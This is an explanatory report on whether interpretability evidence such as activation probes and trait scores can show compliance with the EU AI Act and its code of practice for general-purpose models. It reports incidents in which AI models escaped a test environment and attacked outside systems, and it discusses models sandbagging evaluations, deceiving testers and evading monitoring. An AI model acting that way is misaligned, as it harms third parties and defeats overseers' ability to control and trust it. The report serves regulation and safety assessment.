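# Can interpretability measurements serve as conformity evidence under European AI regulation?

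## What must providers of the most capable models show under the AI Act, and how can they show it?

The AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. One chapter requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to evaluate those models, work out what large-scale harm could come from them, and reduce the risk. Nearly all the evidence companies offer for this comes from testing, which means giving the model tasks and recording what it does. Interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies the computation inside a trained model, has produced another kind of measurement. Researchers record the numbers a model computes while it works and use them to calculate a score for a trait such as deceptiveness. Whether a European regulator could accept such a score as evidence depends first on what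 the law requires a company to prove, and to whom.

### Systems and models

The Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a product with a particular use, such as software that sorts job applications. A model is the trained network that a system runs on, and one model can be used in thousands of products. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an implementation timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026, gives OpenAI's GPTs, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples of models. Lawmakers graded systems by the risk of their use and models by their capabilities.

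The AI Act classes systems that could seriously damage health, safety or fundamental rights as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview page lists exam scoring, credit scoring and robot-assisted surgery among the examples. Before a high-risk system goes on sale, Article 43 requires a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. For most of the uses the Act lists, the provider runs this check itself. Biometric systems, and AI inside products such as medical devices that already need outside approval, can require a notified body, a testing organisation that a national authority has designated. In both cases, the provider then signs a declaration of conformity and puts the CE mark on the product. These requirements don't apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus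 on AI* (2026), a package of amendments dated 8 July 2026, postponed them. The start date moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

General-purpose models have no equivalent procedure. Their providers sign no declaration of conformity, undergo no assessment by a notified body and receive no certificate. So "conformity evidence" for a model can only mean evidence that its provider complies with the duties in Chapter V of the Act, chiefly Article 55 for the most capable models. The phrase has some legal basis, because Article 40, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, extends the presumption of conformity to models as well as to high-risk systems.

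Certification schemes usually accept results only from test methods approved beforehand. Because there is no certificate for general-purpose models, a provider could already include an interpretability result in its documentation. But the lack of a certificate also means that the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these providers, has no pass mark to compare the result with, so a good score gives the provider no definite benefit.

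### Which models fall under Article 55

Article 55 covers general-purpose models with systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of these models (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *AI Act Documents*). The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many people or because they could foreseeably damage things like public health, security or fundamental rights. It must also be able to spread at scale through the products that other companies build on the models. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models (artificialintelligenceact.eu), so the threshold rises as the best models improve.

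Capability is hard to establish in advance, so Article 51 uses training compute as a proxy. The law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The provider must notify the Commission, and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. According to the recital in Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER V*, such a model should have capabilities or impact equivalent to those of models above the threshold, judged on criteria that include the training data and the number of users.

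A count of arithmetic operations determines which providers must address risk, but it doesn't measure what a model is disposed to do. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) lists examples of the risks: offensive hacking, the manipulation of people, damage to fundamental rights, incidents with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear material, and loss of control. Internal measurements attract the most interest for loss of control, because if a model might be hiding what it is doing, its own answers are poor evidence that it is safe. The case for them is weaker for chemical-weapons risk, since a tester can often find out what a model knows by asking it, provided the model does not hold back.

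### The four duties

Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the article in full. Paragraph 1 contains four duties:

- evaluate the model, which includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make it misbehave) in order to find and reduce systemic risks;
- assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, including their sources, whether they stem from the model's development, its release or its use;
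- track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrective measures, without undue delay;
- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

According to Recital 114, which explains the article's purpose, providers should evaluate a model particularly before first placing it on the market, through internal or independent external testing as appropriate. They should also continue to assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's life, so a single report at launch does not fulfil the duty.

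The four duties do not specify where evidence must come from, and there are two possible sources.

Behavioural evidence comes from a model's inputs and outputs. Testers give the model prompts or tasks and look for faults in what it writes or in what it does with its tools, much as a driving examiner counts a learner's faults without seeing what goes on in the learner's head. This evidence includes benchmark scores and transcripts of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It also includes the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, because that reasoning is text the model has produced, even if no user ever sees it. The weakness of behavioural evidence is that a model may behave differently when it is not being tested.

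Internal evidence comes from the numbers inside the model. These may be its weights, which training fixes, or its activations, which are the numbers it computes at each layer for each token (a word or piece of a word). They may also be gradients, which measure how a small change in a weight or activation would change the result. A cholesterol test is similar in that it measures something inside a patient who may feel well. Doctors find the result useful because decades of studies have tied cholesterol to heart disease. A trait score is a number computed from activations and offered as a measure of a trait such as deceptiveness or sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It would need the same sort of backing before it was much use to a regulator.

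### "Standardised protocols and tools"

Providers must evaluate their models "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act defines neither "standardised" nor "state of the art", and for evidence from a model's internals, meeting one requirement can make it harder to meet the other.

A provider could cite the phrase "state of the art" to justify using internal measurements, at least where leading laboratories already use them in their own safety work. Arguably, the phrase could one day require such measurements, if they came to detect problems that behavioural tests miss. The word "standardised" is harder to satisfy. Two laboratories that each build a detector for deception will probably train it on different examples, read it from different layers and set different thresholds, and so report numbers that nobody can compare.

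How much this counts against interpretability measurements depends on how strictly one reads "standardised". If it meant that a standards body had adopted the protocol, most behavioural tests would fail as well, because no European standard for evaluating these models exists. Providers would then have a duty they could not perform, which is a good reason to doubt that reading. On a looser reading, a protocol qualifies if it is written down, fixed in advance and described well enough for others to repeat. Many benchmarks meet that description. A measurement from inside a model could in principle do so too, though outsiders would need access to the model's activations to repeat it, and few have that. The looser reading seems better, but no Commission decision or court judgment has settled the matter.

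The only method that Article 55 names is adversarial testing, which is nearly always behavioural. Because the article says "including" adversarial testing, this testing is compulsory, but the evaluation can have other parts. A provider could therefore add probes, which are small classifiers that detect a property from a model's activations, but could not use them to replace adversarial testing.

Article 53 of the Act requires providers to keep technical documentation and give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI lists what the documentation must contain, and Section 2 of the annex adds requirements for models with systemic risk. Providers of these models must describe their evaluation strategies and results in detail, including the criteria, the metrics and the method for identifying limitations. The evaluations may use publicly available protocols and tools or other methodologies. Where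 applicable, providers must also describe their adversarial testing, any adaptations of the model such as alignment training and fine-tuning, and how the software components fit together.

The allowance for other methodologies probably gives providers more room to use evidence from a model's internals than anything else in the Act itself. A provider could include a trait score in that file, with its threshold, error rate and known failure cases. But the duty is only to describe. The AI Office learns what the provider chose to measure and how the provider interprets it, without receiving the activations.

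### Three routes to showing compliance

Article 55(2) gives providers three ways to show that they meet the four duties. The duties are the same whichever way a provider chooses, but some ways require the provider to do more to demonstrate compliance.

A harmonised standard has the strongest legal effect. This is a European standard that a standards organisation adopts at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has published the standard's reference in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that complies with it enjoys a presumption of conformity. If such a standard set out a procedure for testing whether a model resists human control, a provider that followed the procedure would be presumed to have met that part of the evaluation duty, and the AI Office would have to show otherwise. Under Article 40, the presumption holds only "to the extent that those standards cover those requirements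 or obligations", so the provider would still have to show by other means that it reports incidents properly and protects its servers. This is hypothetical for now, since the Commission had not requested a standard for models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament timeline.

Until a standard is available, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The only code so far under Article 56 is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Overview of the Code of Practice*, 2025). The Safety and Security chapter corresponds to Article 55, and "the Code" below means that chapter unless otherwise stated. In outline, a signatory commits to a risk-management framework and, before releasing a model, sends the AI Office a Model Report in which it justifies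 its judgement that the model's systemic risks are acceptable.

Following the Code has less legal effect than following a standard. In recital 41 of the Digital Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council wrote in July 2026 that codes of practice have limited legal effect and "do not grant a presumption of conformity". They gave this as a reason to simplify the procedure, and removed the Commission's power to approve a code by implementing act, a formal legal instrument that would have given the code general validity across the EU. Providers can now rely on a code once its adequacy has been assessed.

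In a dispute, the Code would not be comparable to harmonised standards, because a signatory that has done everything in it can still face the argument that it has not met Article 55. The Commission nonetheless presents the Code as a practical compliance tool comparable to those standards, and in daily use the two may well be comparable.

Signatories do get an easier relationship with the supervisor. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, cites the Commission's guidelines, under which signatories can expect increased trust, while companies outside the Code can expect more information requests and demands for more detail. Signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Meta is the most prominent company that has not signed. A provider can also sign only part of the Code, as Elon Musk's xAI did in 2025 when it accepted just the Safety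 and Security chapter.

A provider that follows neither a standard nor the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance for assessment by the Commission". The Act contains no template or list of acceptable methods for this, so the provider builds its own case and the Commission decides whether it is adequate.

The routes to compliance that carry more legal effect generally leave a provider less freedom to choose its evidence. A harmonised standard would fix the methods, and a measurement it left out would earn no presumption of conformity. A provider using alternative means could in theory rest much of its argument on measurements from inside the model, but it would lack the goodwill that signatories of the Code enjoy, and the regulator would have no precedent and a good deal of discretion. A company with a strong interpretability team therefore seems more likely to try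 this contested kind of evidence under the Code, where it can present internal results alongside conventional tests and lose little if the AI Office is unimpressed.

### What the AI Office can do with the answers

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

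The AI Office has increasingly strong powers under Articles 91 to 93. Article 91 lets it demand documents and information, which would include a Model Report and the test results behind it. Article 92 lets it evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may include the model's weights. Article 93 lets it require a provider to comply with its obligations, add safeguards or, in the extreme case, restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Before using Article 93, it may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider offers commitments that address a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle an investigation by promising to change their conduct.

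Article 101 sets fines of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). Christoph estimates that 3 percent would be more than 9 billion euros for Alphabet. A provider can be fined for breaking the substantive rules, for ignoring an information request, or for answering one with incorrect, incomplete or misleading information. A company that offered an internal trait score as proof of a model's honesty, but left out the conditions under which it knew the score to fail, could therefore be fined for the omission alone, even if the model was honest.

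*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted on 20 July, sets out the enforcement procedure in detail. The Commission can use its investigative powers before it opens proceedings that might lead to a fine. In urgent cases it can also order interim measures at that stage, up to keeping a model off the market, on a prima facie finding of an infringement. Once the Commission has sent its preliminary findings, the provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing and submit evidence. The regulation does not restrict the kind of evidence, but the material must be correct, complete and not misleading, and presented in a "clear, well-structured and intelligible manner". That is a demanding standard for arguments based on a neural network's activations. A provider could therefore use internal measurements in its defence as well as in its routine paperwork, but the Commission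 would read them much more critically in a defence.

The Digital Omnibus postponed many of the requirements for high-risk systems but left the August 2026 date for models unchanged. Apart from the change to codes of practice, its main effect on model providers is indirect. It gave the AI Office new powers over certain AI systems, including those that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as most of the big chatbots are. The AI Office can now inspect business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain how such a system works. The European Parliament and Council also made the Commission responsible for any third-party conformity assessment these systems need. These powers apply to the systems, so the AI Office still uses Articles 91 to 93 to enforce the Article 55 duties on the underlying models.

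### Enforcement so far

In late August 2026 the Commission's AI Office sent written information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the United States, Europe and Asia. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) describes them as the Commission's first regulatory move under the Act. Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models.

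By then the AI Office had real incidents to deal with. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Days later Anthropic reported that Claude models had attacked the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to Euronext's *EU talks OpenAI Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, both companies told the Commission before they told the public and handed over documents voluntarily. The AI Office found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), which cites reporting by Euronews.

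In November the Commission sent both companies more questions, which Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, summarises from an account by the news site Rapporteur. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected, and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices in response. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor. The Scientific Panel, a body of 60 independent experts that advises the AI Office, had discussed monitoring and the loss-of-control incidents at a special meeting on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page.

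That question about monitoring is the closest the public enforcement record comes to internal evidence. The usual worry is that developers and evaluators rely heavily on reading what a model writes while it reasons, and that this text may become less legible or less faithful to what the model is doing. If that happens, much of today's behavioural evidence will lose value and regulators will have more reason to be interested in measurements from inside the model, although those measurements will be no more accurate than before. Nothing in the published accounts indicates that the Commission has asked either company for activations or probe results.

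The same newsletter reports an open letter to EU leaders from three civil society organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain. They complain that the Act's most demanding obligations rest on providers' own declarations, and they want the EU to build its own capacity to verify those claims, including evaluation results. Their complaint already applies to behavioural evidence, and it would apply more strongly to a number that only the provider can compute. Staffing is part of the difficulty, since the AI Office had more than 140 employees in June 2026 but just over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*.

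Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report of 4 December that the Commission is preparing investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. These could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

Lawyers have argued that such a case would fall outside the AI Office's authority, because the Act exempts research and both incidents happened during testing. But people familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The wording of Article 55 gives this view some support, since it covers systemic risks from a model's development as well as from its release and use. If the Commission's view prevails, providers will have to justify how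 they handle models before release, when they have complete access to the models' internals but little evidence of how the models behave in use.

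## How does the code of practice treat internal and behavioural evidence?

The Safety and Security chapter of the Code does not use the word "interpretability", but it affects what a signatory can do with a measurement from inside a model through its rules on how signatories test their models, what access the testers get and what goes into the Model Report. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) organises these rules into ten commitments. For each model, a signatory identifies the systemic risks, analyses them, decides whether they are acceptable and adds safeguards if they are not. Most of the rules that matter for evidence are in Commitment 3, on risk analysis, and Appendix 3, which sets quality requirements for model evaluations.

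### Where the Code relies on behaviour

Measure 3.2 requires signatories to evaluate a model's capabilities, propensities, affordances and effects. A capability is what the model can do, a propensity is what it tends to do, and an affordance is what its setting lets it do, such as running code. The example methods are question-and-answer sets, task-based evaluations, benchmarks, red-teaming, human uplift studies (which measure how much a model helps people with a task), model organisms (models that researchers give a flaw in order to study it), simulations, and proxy evaluations for classified material. Testers normally score all of these by what the model does or what a person does with its help. Researchers can also examine the internals of model organisms, but Measure 3.2 does not mention this.

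These are only examples, and the glossary defines "model evaluation" loosely, as a technique for assessing systemic risk that signatories can use at any stage. The definition doesn't limit evaluations to prompts and answers, so running a probe over a model's activations would probably count as one.

The definition of deception leaves less room for internal evidence. Samwald and colleagues define it as "model behaviours that systematically produce false beliefs in others", which includes behaviour that evades oversight. Under this definition, a high score from a deception probe is at most a sign that deception is happening or likely. A signatory can attach a transcript of its model lying, but if it has only a probe score, it also has to argue that the score is connected to something the model did.

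The glossary's example of deception complicates this, because it describes a model that detects an evaluation and underperforms. If a model fails a test of its hacking skills, it may lack the skills, or it may have detected the test and deliberately underperformed, and its answers could be identical in both cases. Whether it detected the test is a fact about its internal state. Testers can investigate this indirectly, by disguising the test or fine-tuning the model to show its full ability, but internal evidence could add information that the answers alone do not contain.

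Appendix 1.3.2 describes propensities as "inclinations or tendencies of a model to exhibit some behaviours or patterns". Its list includes misalignment with human intent, discriminatory bias, hallucination, lawlessness and power-seeking. Most of the list describes conduct, so "patterns" probably doesn't cover patterns in activations, though one could argue that it does.

The rules for deciding whether a risk is acceptable show the same preference. Under Measure 4.1, a signatory sets risk tiers in advance and then works out which tier its model has reached. The tiers must be measurable and defined in terms of capabilities, but they may "additionally incorporate" propensities, risk estimates or other suitable metrics. For most risks, a signatory can use another kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable, but not for the four risks that the Code specifies: chemical, biological, radiological and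 nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation.

The rule is an odd fit for loss of control, which the Code traces partly to misalignment, deception and power-seeking. These have more to do with what a model is inclined to do than with what it can do. The rule is defensible because a model that cannot plan or act for long without help will not escape human control, whatever its inclinations, and testers have more experience in measuring capabilities. But it means that a trait score can only refine a tier defined by capabilities. A signatory could write a tier for models that can do a week of AI research unsupervised and also score above some threshold for concealment, but could not base a tier on the concealment score alone.

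Measure 7.3 requires signatories to include in the Model Report all evaluation results that are relevant to understanding the systemic risks, and to explain how they ran and scored each evaluation. Signatories are free not to run a probe, but if a probe counts as a model evaluation and they run it, they must report any result that bears on a systemic risk, even if it is unfavourable.

They must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the AI Office asks, so that the Office can interpret the results independently. For a behavioural test, an official can read the five transcripts and check whether the grader marked them sensibly. For a probe, the samples contain the text the model processed but not the activations from which the provider calculated the score. The official could judge whether a passage looks deceptive, but could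 not tell why the probe gave it 0.9 and not 0.2.

### Where the Code admits internal evidence

Appendix 3.4 contains the code's most explicit reference to a model's internals. Evaluation teams must have adequate access to the model, "including, as appropriate, access to model activations, gradients, logits". Logits are the raw scores that a model assigns to each possible next token. The glossary defines "including" as introducing a minimum, and "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk. Together, these definitions seem to oblige a signatory to provide activations only when a sound evaluation needs them. A team would have a fairly good claim to activations if it planned to use a probe, but none if it only planned to run a benchmark. The signatory must also consider the security risks of such access and protect against them.

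Appendix 3.5 extends this access to independent external evaluators, whom signatories must normally involve before release. Access is narrower after release. Measure 3.5 gives external evaluators free access to the most capable version of the model on the market, the version with the fewest safety mitigations, and the chains-of-thought (the written reasoning) of both, where available. It does not include activations, so outside researchers studying a released model have to work from text unless its weights are public. The Code gives no reason for this, but the drafters may have thought deeper access too risky for a larger and less closely supervised group.

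Signatories themselves have more scope to use internal evidence after release. One monitoring method in Measure 3.5 is to watch aspects of a model that are "not transparent to third parties", such as hidden chains-of-thought. The activations of a closed model also fit that description, so a company that ran probes on live traffic could present the probes as part of its post-market monitoring.

Appendix 3.2 may matter more in the long run than any of these access rules. It covers elicitation, which means getting a model to show everything it can do or tends to do. Signatories must use at least state-of-the-art techniques that minimise the risk of deception during evaluations, such as sandbagging (deliberate underperformance). The appendix suggests conventional methods: more computing time per answer, better tools and scaffolding (the software around a model that lets it act), fine-tuning and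 prompt engineering. But the duty is to minimise the risk by whatever technique does so, and a probe that reliably detected sandbagging would serve that purpose directly.

Companies did not at first describe their elicitation work in those terms. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares developers' safety practices, set out what eight of them had reported in late 2025 that was relevant to Appendix 3.2. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had reported methods such as repeated attempts, tool use and scaffolding. Anthropic and OpenAI had also reported using "helpful-only" versions of their models, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests. The comparison lists nothing for the other five companies, and no internal methods for any of the eight. It covers only what companies chose to disclose about elicitation, so it is weak evidence about what they did in private.

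The glossary entry on internal validity comes close to mentioning interpretability. Samwald and colleagues list "transparency-increasing techniques" among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound. Their example is reasoning traces that are legible to evaluators and representative of the model's "inner workings" (their quotation marks). Such traces are still behavioural evidence, but anyone who claims that a trace represents what happens inside the model has to support that claim, and reading more of the model's text provides only limited support. The entry also mentions techniques to measure a model's ability to evade oversight, without restricting them to a particular kind.

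Other provisions give internal evidence some support:

- Appendix 1.3.3 lists a "lack of appropriate model explainability or transparency" among the possible sources of systemic risk. Signatories have to consider it when they identify risks, but the Code does not require them to make a model explainable.
- Measure 7.5 requires signatories to report material changes in the risk landscape, for example if a model's chain-of-thought becomes less legible to humans. The Commission's question to OpenAI and Anthropic in November 2026, about models becoming harder to monitor, covers much the same ground.
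- Measure 9.2 requires a root cause analysis after a serious incident. It must describe the outputs that led to the incident and the factors that contributed to them, which could include what investigators find in the activations.
- Recital (f) concerns providers that can demonstrate equal or better safety through more efficient alternative means. It describes such innovations as advances in the state of the art that merit consideration for wider adoption.

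Before relying on an innovative method under Recital (f), a provider has to demonstrate an equal or better outcome. That is harder than running a probe, which often takes little compute once someone has built it. The recital guides how the commitments are interpreted but doesn't replace any of them. Under Measure 10.1, a signatory that relies on an innovative method must keep a record of why it chose that method and show the record to the AI Office on request.

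Measure 1.2 is probably the easiest place to start using internal measurements. It requires "lighter-touch" evaluations throughout a model's life, at trigger points that the signatory sets, such as a given amount of training compute. These evaluations need not meet the standards of Appendix 3. A company could run the same probes on every checkpoint (a copy of the model saved partway through training) and order a full assessment if a score jumped. This would be useful even if nobody accepted the score as proof of anything.

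However, a company that measures its model more closely could lose an exemption that a company measuring less would keep. A signatory can skip external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model that qualifies as a safe reference. Among other conditions, the signatory must know of no difference in the models' characteristics, including propensities, that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. A worrying probe result might reveal such a difference.

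### The three tests of rigour

Evaluations in a full risk assessment must meet "high scientific and technical rigour". Appendix 3.1 breaks this down into internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, which the glossary defines. The same definitions apply to benchmarks and trait scores.

Internal validity means that the results are as accurate as scientifically possible in the evaluation setting and free from methodological faults that could undermine them. A signatory may show this with large enough samples, tests of statistical significance, controls for confounding variables and spurious correlations, and a strict separation of training data from test data. It may also rerun the evaluation under different conditions, or withhold information that might bias human annotators' labels. These are ordinary experimental checks, and they apply easily to probes. Spurious correlation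 is the obvious concern. If all the deceptive examples in a probe's training set are longer than the honest ones, the probe may learn to detect length instead of deception.

An evaluation has external validity if its results are a fair guide to "model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Signatories may show this by documenting the environment, how varied it is and how it differs from the real world. Because the definition refers to behaviour, a measurement of activations, however careful, meets it only if it indicates how the model will act in use. A provider therefore cannot defend a trait score purely as a description of the model's internal state. The provider needs behavioural data to validate the score, at least where behaviour can be observed.

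That requirement is reasonable, since the law is concerned with harm. It is also awkward, because internal measurements are most attractive when behaviour is an unreliable guide, such as when a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test. A provider might get round this by validating its probe on model organisms, which are models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden flaw. It would then have to argue that the probe also detects flaws that arise naturally.

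The code's glossary defines reproducibility as the ability to get consistent results from the same input data, computational techniques, code and conditions, so that other people can validate or improve on them. Evidence of it may include successful peer review, reproduction by independent third parties, secure release of the evaluation data, code and documentation to the AI Office, or the use of public APIs. An outsider with the code and an API key can often rerun a benchmark, but rerunning a probe also requires access to the model's activations, which the public API of a closed model does not normally supply. The glossary does not list activations or weights among the things to release, although its list is only illustrative.

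None of these criteria is quite the same as construct validity, which is how well a measurement captures the concept it is named after. A deception score could be statistically sound, repeatable and even a fair predictor of bad behaviour while tracking something other than deception, such as whether the model is writing fiction. A regulator could raise that objection under internal validity, as confounding, but a separate heading in the Code would make it easier to raise. The gap also affects behavioural tests, since a benchmark for "honesty" can just as easily measure something else.

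### How "state of the art" could raise the requirement

The Act does not define "state of the art", but Samwald and colleagues do, and they distinguish it from best practice. Best practice is what providers of these models accept among themselves as the best way to assess and mitigate systemic risk. The state of the art is "the forefront of relevant research, governance, and technology that goes beyond best practice". So a signatory cannot defend an old method by saying that its competitors use it. Measure 3.2 requires evaluations that are "at least" state of the art, and Appendix 3.2 uses the same wording for elicitation.

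The requirement can become stricter without anyone amending the Code, because research advances. Suppose several laboratories show that a probe catches sandbagging that the usual tests miss, and outside researchers replicate the finding. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case for the model's safety. One listed example is a development that materially improves the state of the art in evaluation methods. Under Measure 1.2, those grounds also trigger a new full risk assessment, although the signatory need not repeat earlier work that is still appropriate. The new assessment must use at least state-of-the-art evaluations, which by then would arguably include the probe, even if it was optional when the signatory released its model.

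Signatories would face the question regularly even without such a discovery, because they must send the AI Office an updated Model Report for their most capable models at least every six months. There are a few exceptions, such as when the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed.

Several things limit the effect. A better method triggers an update only if it materially undermines the case for the model's safety, and many safety cases would still hold. If a provider has shown that its model cannot help with bioweapons even after extensive fine-tuning for that purpose, a new sandbagging detector may not change much. Measure 3.2 also requires methods to be appropriate for the model and the risk, and recital (a) allows less advanced methods if they can conclusively rule out a systemic risk. The Code does not appoint anyone to decide when a technique has become state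 of the art, so the signatory judges this first and the AI Office can dispute it later.

Interpretability results could also trigger an update by discrediting other evidence. The grounds for an update under Measure 7.6 include developments that materially undermine the external validity of earlier evaluations. If researchers found from a model's activations that it recognised most of its safety tests as tests, its good behaviour in them would be much weaker evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. The signatory might then have to reassess the model, even if the reassessment used only better-disguised behavioural tests. Internal evidence seems more likely to matter soon in this way, because casting doubt on an evaluation is easier than replacing it.

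So the AI Office could come to expect interpretability evidence under this text, though the Code now only permits it. That has not happened yet, and it would require someone to show that an internal method finds real problems that good behavioural testing misses. If someone does, companies will probably first face pressure to use such methods under the duty to minimise deception during evaluations, and when assessing loss of control. The text also creates a slightly perverse incentive not to publish a strong internal method, since a company that does so helps raise the standard that it and its rivals must meet.

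### Why the Code does not prescribe interpretability

The drafters published three versions between November 2024 and March 2025, and the final text followed in July. Their general approach was to specify outcomes and let companies choose the methods. The European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, defended this approach for safety mitigations because the field had "few established solutions that are known to work" and a fixed set of measures might become outdated or even counterproductive. The passage was not about evaluations, but its reasoning applies at least as well to interpretability, where the methods were newer. Evaluations have a prominent place in the Code partly because Article 55 requires them, while the article contains no similar reference to interpretability.

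The drafting principles in the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contain another reason. The drafters wanted measures that companies could not easily circumvent, and tried to avoid "unnecessary use of proxy terms or metrics". A rule capping a model's score on a deception probe would have relied on such a proxy, because a company could train the model to score below the cap without making it more honest.

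Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, is enthusiastic about interpretability, but in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* he advised against mandating it at that time. He argued that the practice was too undeveloped for lawmakers to know what to require. He preferred a rule that companies disclose their safety practices, including how they use interpretability to test models before release, so that they could learn from one another. The Code partly achieves this, but the full Model Report goes to the AI Office, and the public gets at most a summary with high-level descriptions, from which a competitor would learn little about how to build a good probe.

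On balance, internal evidence has a stronger place in the final text than in the second draft. The example methods are almost the same, with only task-based evaluations added, but the rules on access became more specific. In the second draft, signatories committed to "working towards" more grey-box and white-box access for evaluators, meaning partial or full access to a model's internals, subject to a cost-benefit analysis. The final version names activations and gradients. One lobbying submission on the third draft proposed dropping the emphasis on such access in favour of more flexible ways of working with outside experts. The phrase "as appropriate" in Appendix 3.4 leaves companies some of that flexibility.

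The duty on sandbagging also became firmer. The second draft would have committed signatories to "striving" to use methods that minimise it, while the final text requires them to ensure that their techniques do so. The second draft's account of internal validity also lacks the reference to a model's "inner workings".

The drafters also removed a fourth test of rigour, portability. It would have required evaluations that other researchers could implement "consistently and seamlessly" and that depended as little as possible on the particular model. The draft's target for larger companies was that 25 percent of evaluations be fully portable. A general portability requirement would have put interpretability at an initial disadvantage compared with question sets, which can move from one model to another with little effort. Two models represent the same concept with different numbers, so somebody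 normally has to train a new probe for each.

In the second draft, an evaluation method counted as "state of the art" if the majority of AI safety researchers would accept it as among the best indicators of a model's capabilities, propensities or effects. A provider could have settled whether probes qualified by surveying researchers, and in late 2024 it might well have found no majority in favour. The final definition refers to the forefront of research and does not mention agreement. A new technique can therefore qualify sooner, but a company has less certainty about whether it does.

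The second draft also set numerical targets, for example that 80 percent of the evaluations for the highest risk tier be state of the art and that half of them be reproduced. The drafters had dropped all such targets by the third draft. This leaves the AI Office to judge the quality of evidence case by case, which suits unusual kinds of evidence if officials have the time and expertise to assess them.

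### What guidance exists

The Code's drafters expected the AI Office to fill in details. Their statement, reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, recommends regular reviews of the text, for example every two years, and continuous guidance on how to comply as the technology develops. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page, the companies that signed have also formed a Signatory Taskforce, which the AI Office chairs, to make sure they apply the Code consistently. The taskforce would be a natural place to agree on what a provider should disclose about a probe.

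The most detailed guidance so far deals with other parts of the Code. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal analysis of Commitment 8, which concerns who inside a company is responsible for systemic risk. It interprets the commitment by its wording, context and purpose, compares it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and ends with recommendations and a checklist. There seems to be no similar analysis of Commitment 3 or Appendix 3, though one could settle when access to activations is "appropriate", or what a provider must do to show that a trait score has external validity.

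The AI Office's work on evaluations has concentrated on who carries them out. In July 2026, it presented experts from 19 organisations with a system for scoring external evaluators on their qualifications and independence. It responded to their comments in the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published in October. The response sets out the AI Office's current views, which it may revise as the field develops.

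In late November the European Commission's *Call for participants* invited proposals for an online workshop in January 2027 on embedded evaluations, in which independent evaluators work inside a company for an extended period with access much like an employee's. Its examples of what evaluators might see include internal-only models, training data, deployment logs, monitoring systems and incident records. The examples do not include activations, but the list is open, and the AI Office has asked for suggestions about what access would be appropriate.

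## What do harmonised standards say about evidence from inside a model?

Under the Code, the AI Office judges each trait score case by case. A harmonised standard could settle much of this in advance by specifying which methods are good enough and giving providers who use them a presumption of conformity. No such standard exists for general-purpose models. The standards now in preparation cover high-risk systems, but they give some idea of what European standard-setters expect from a measurement.

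### How a standard comes about

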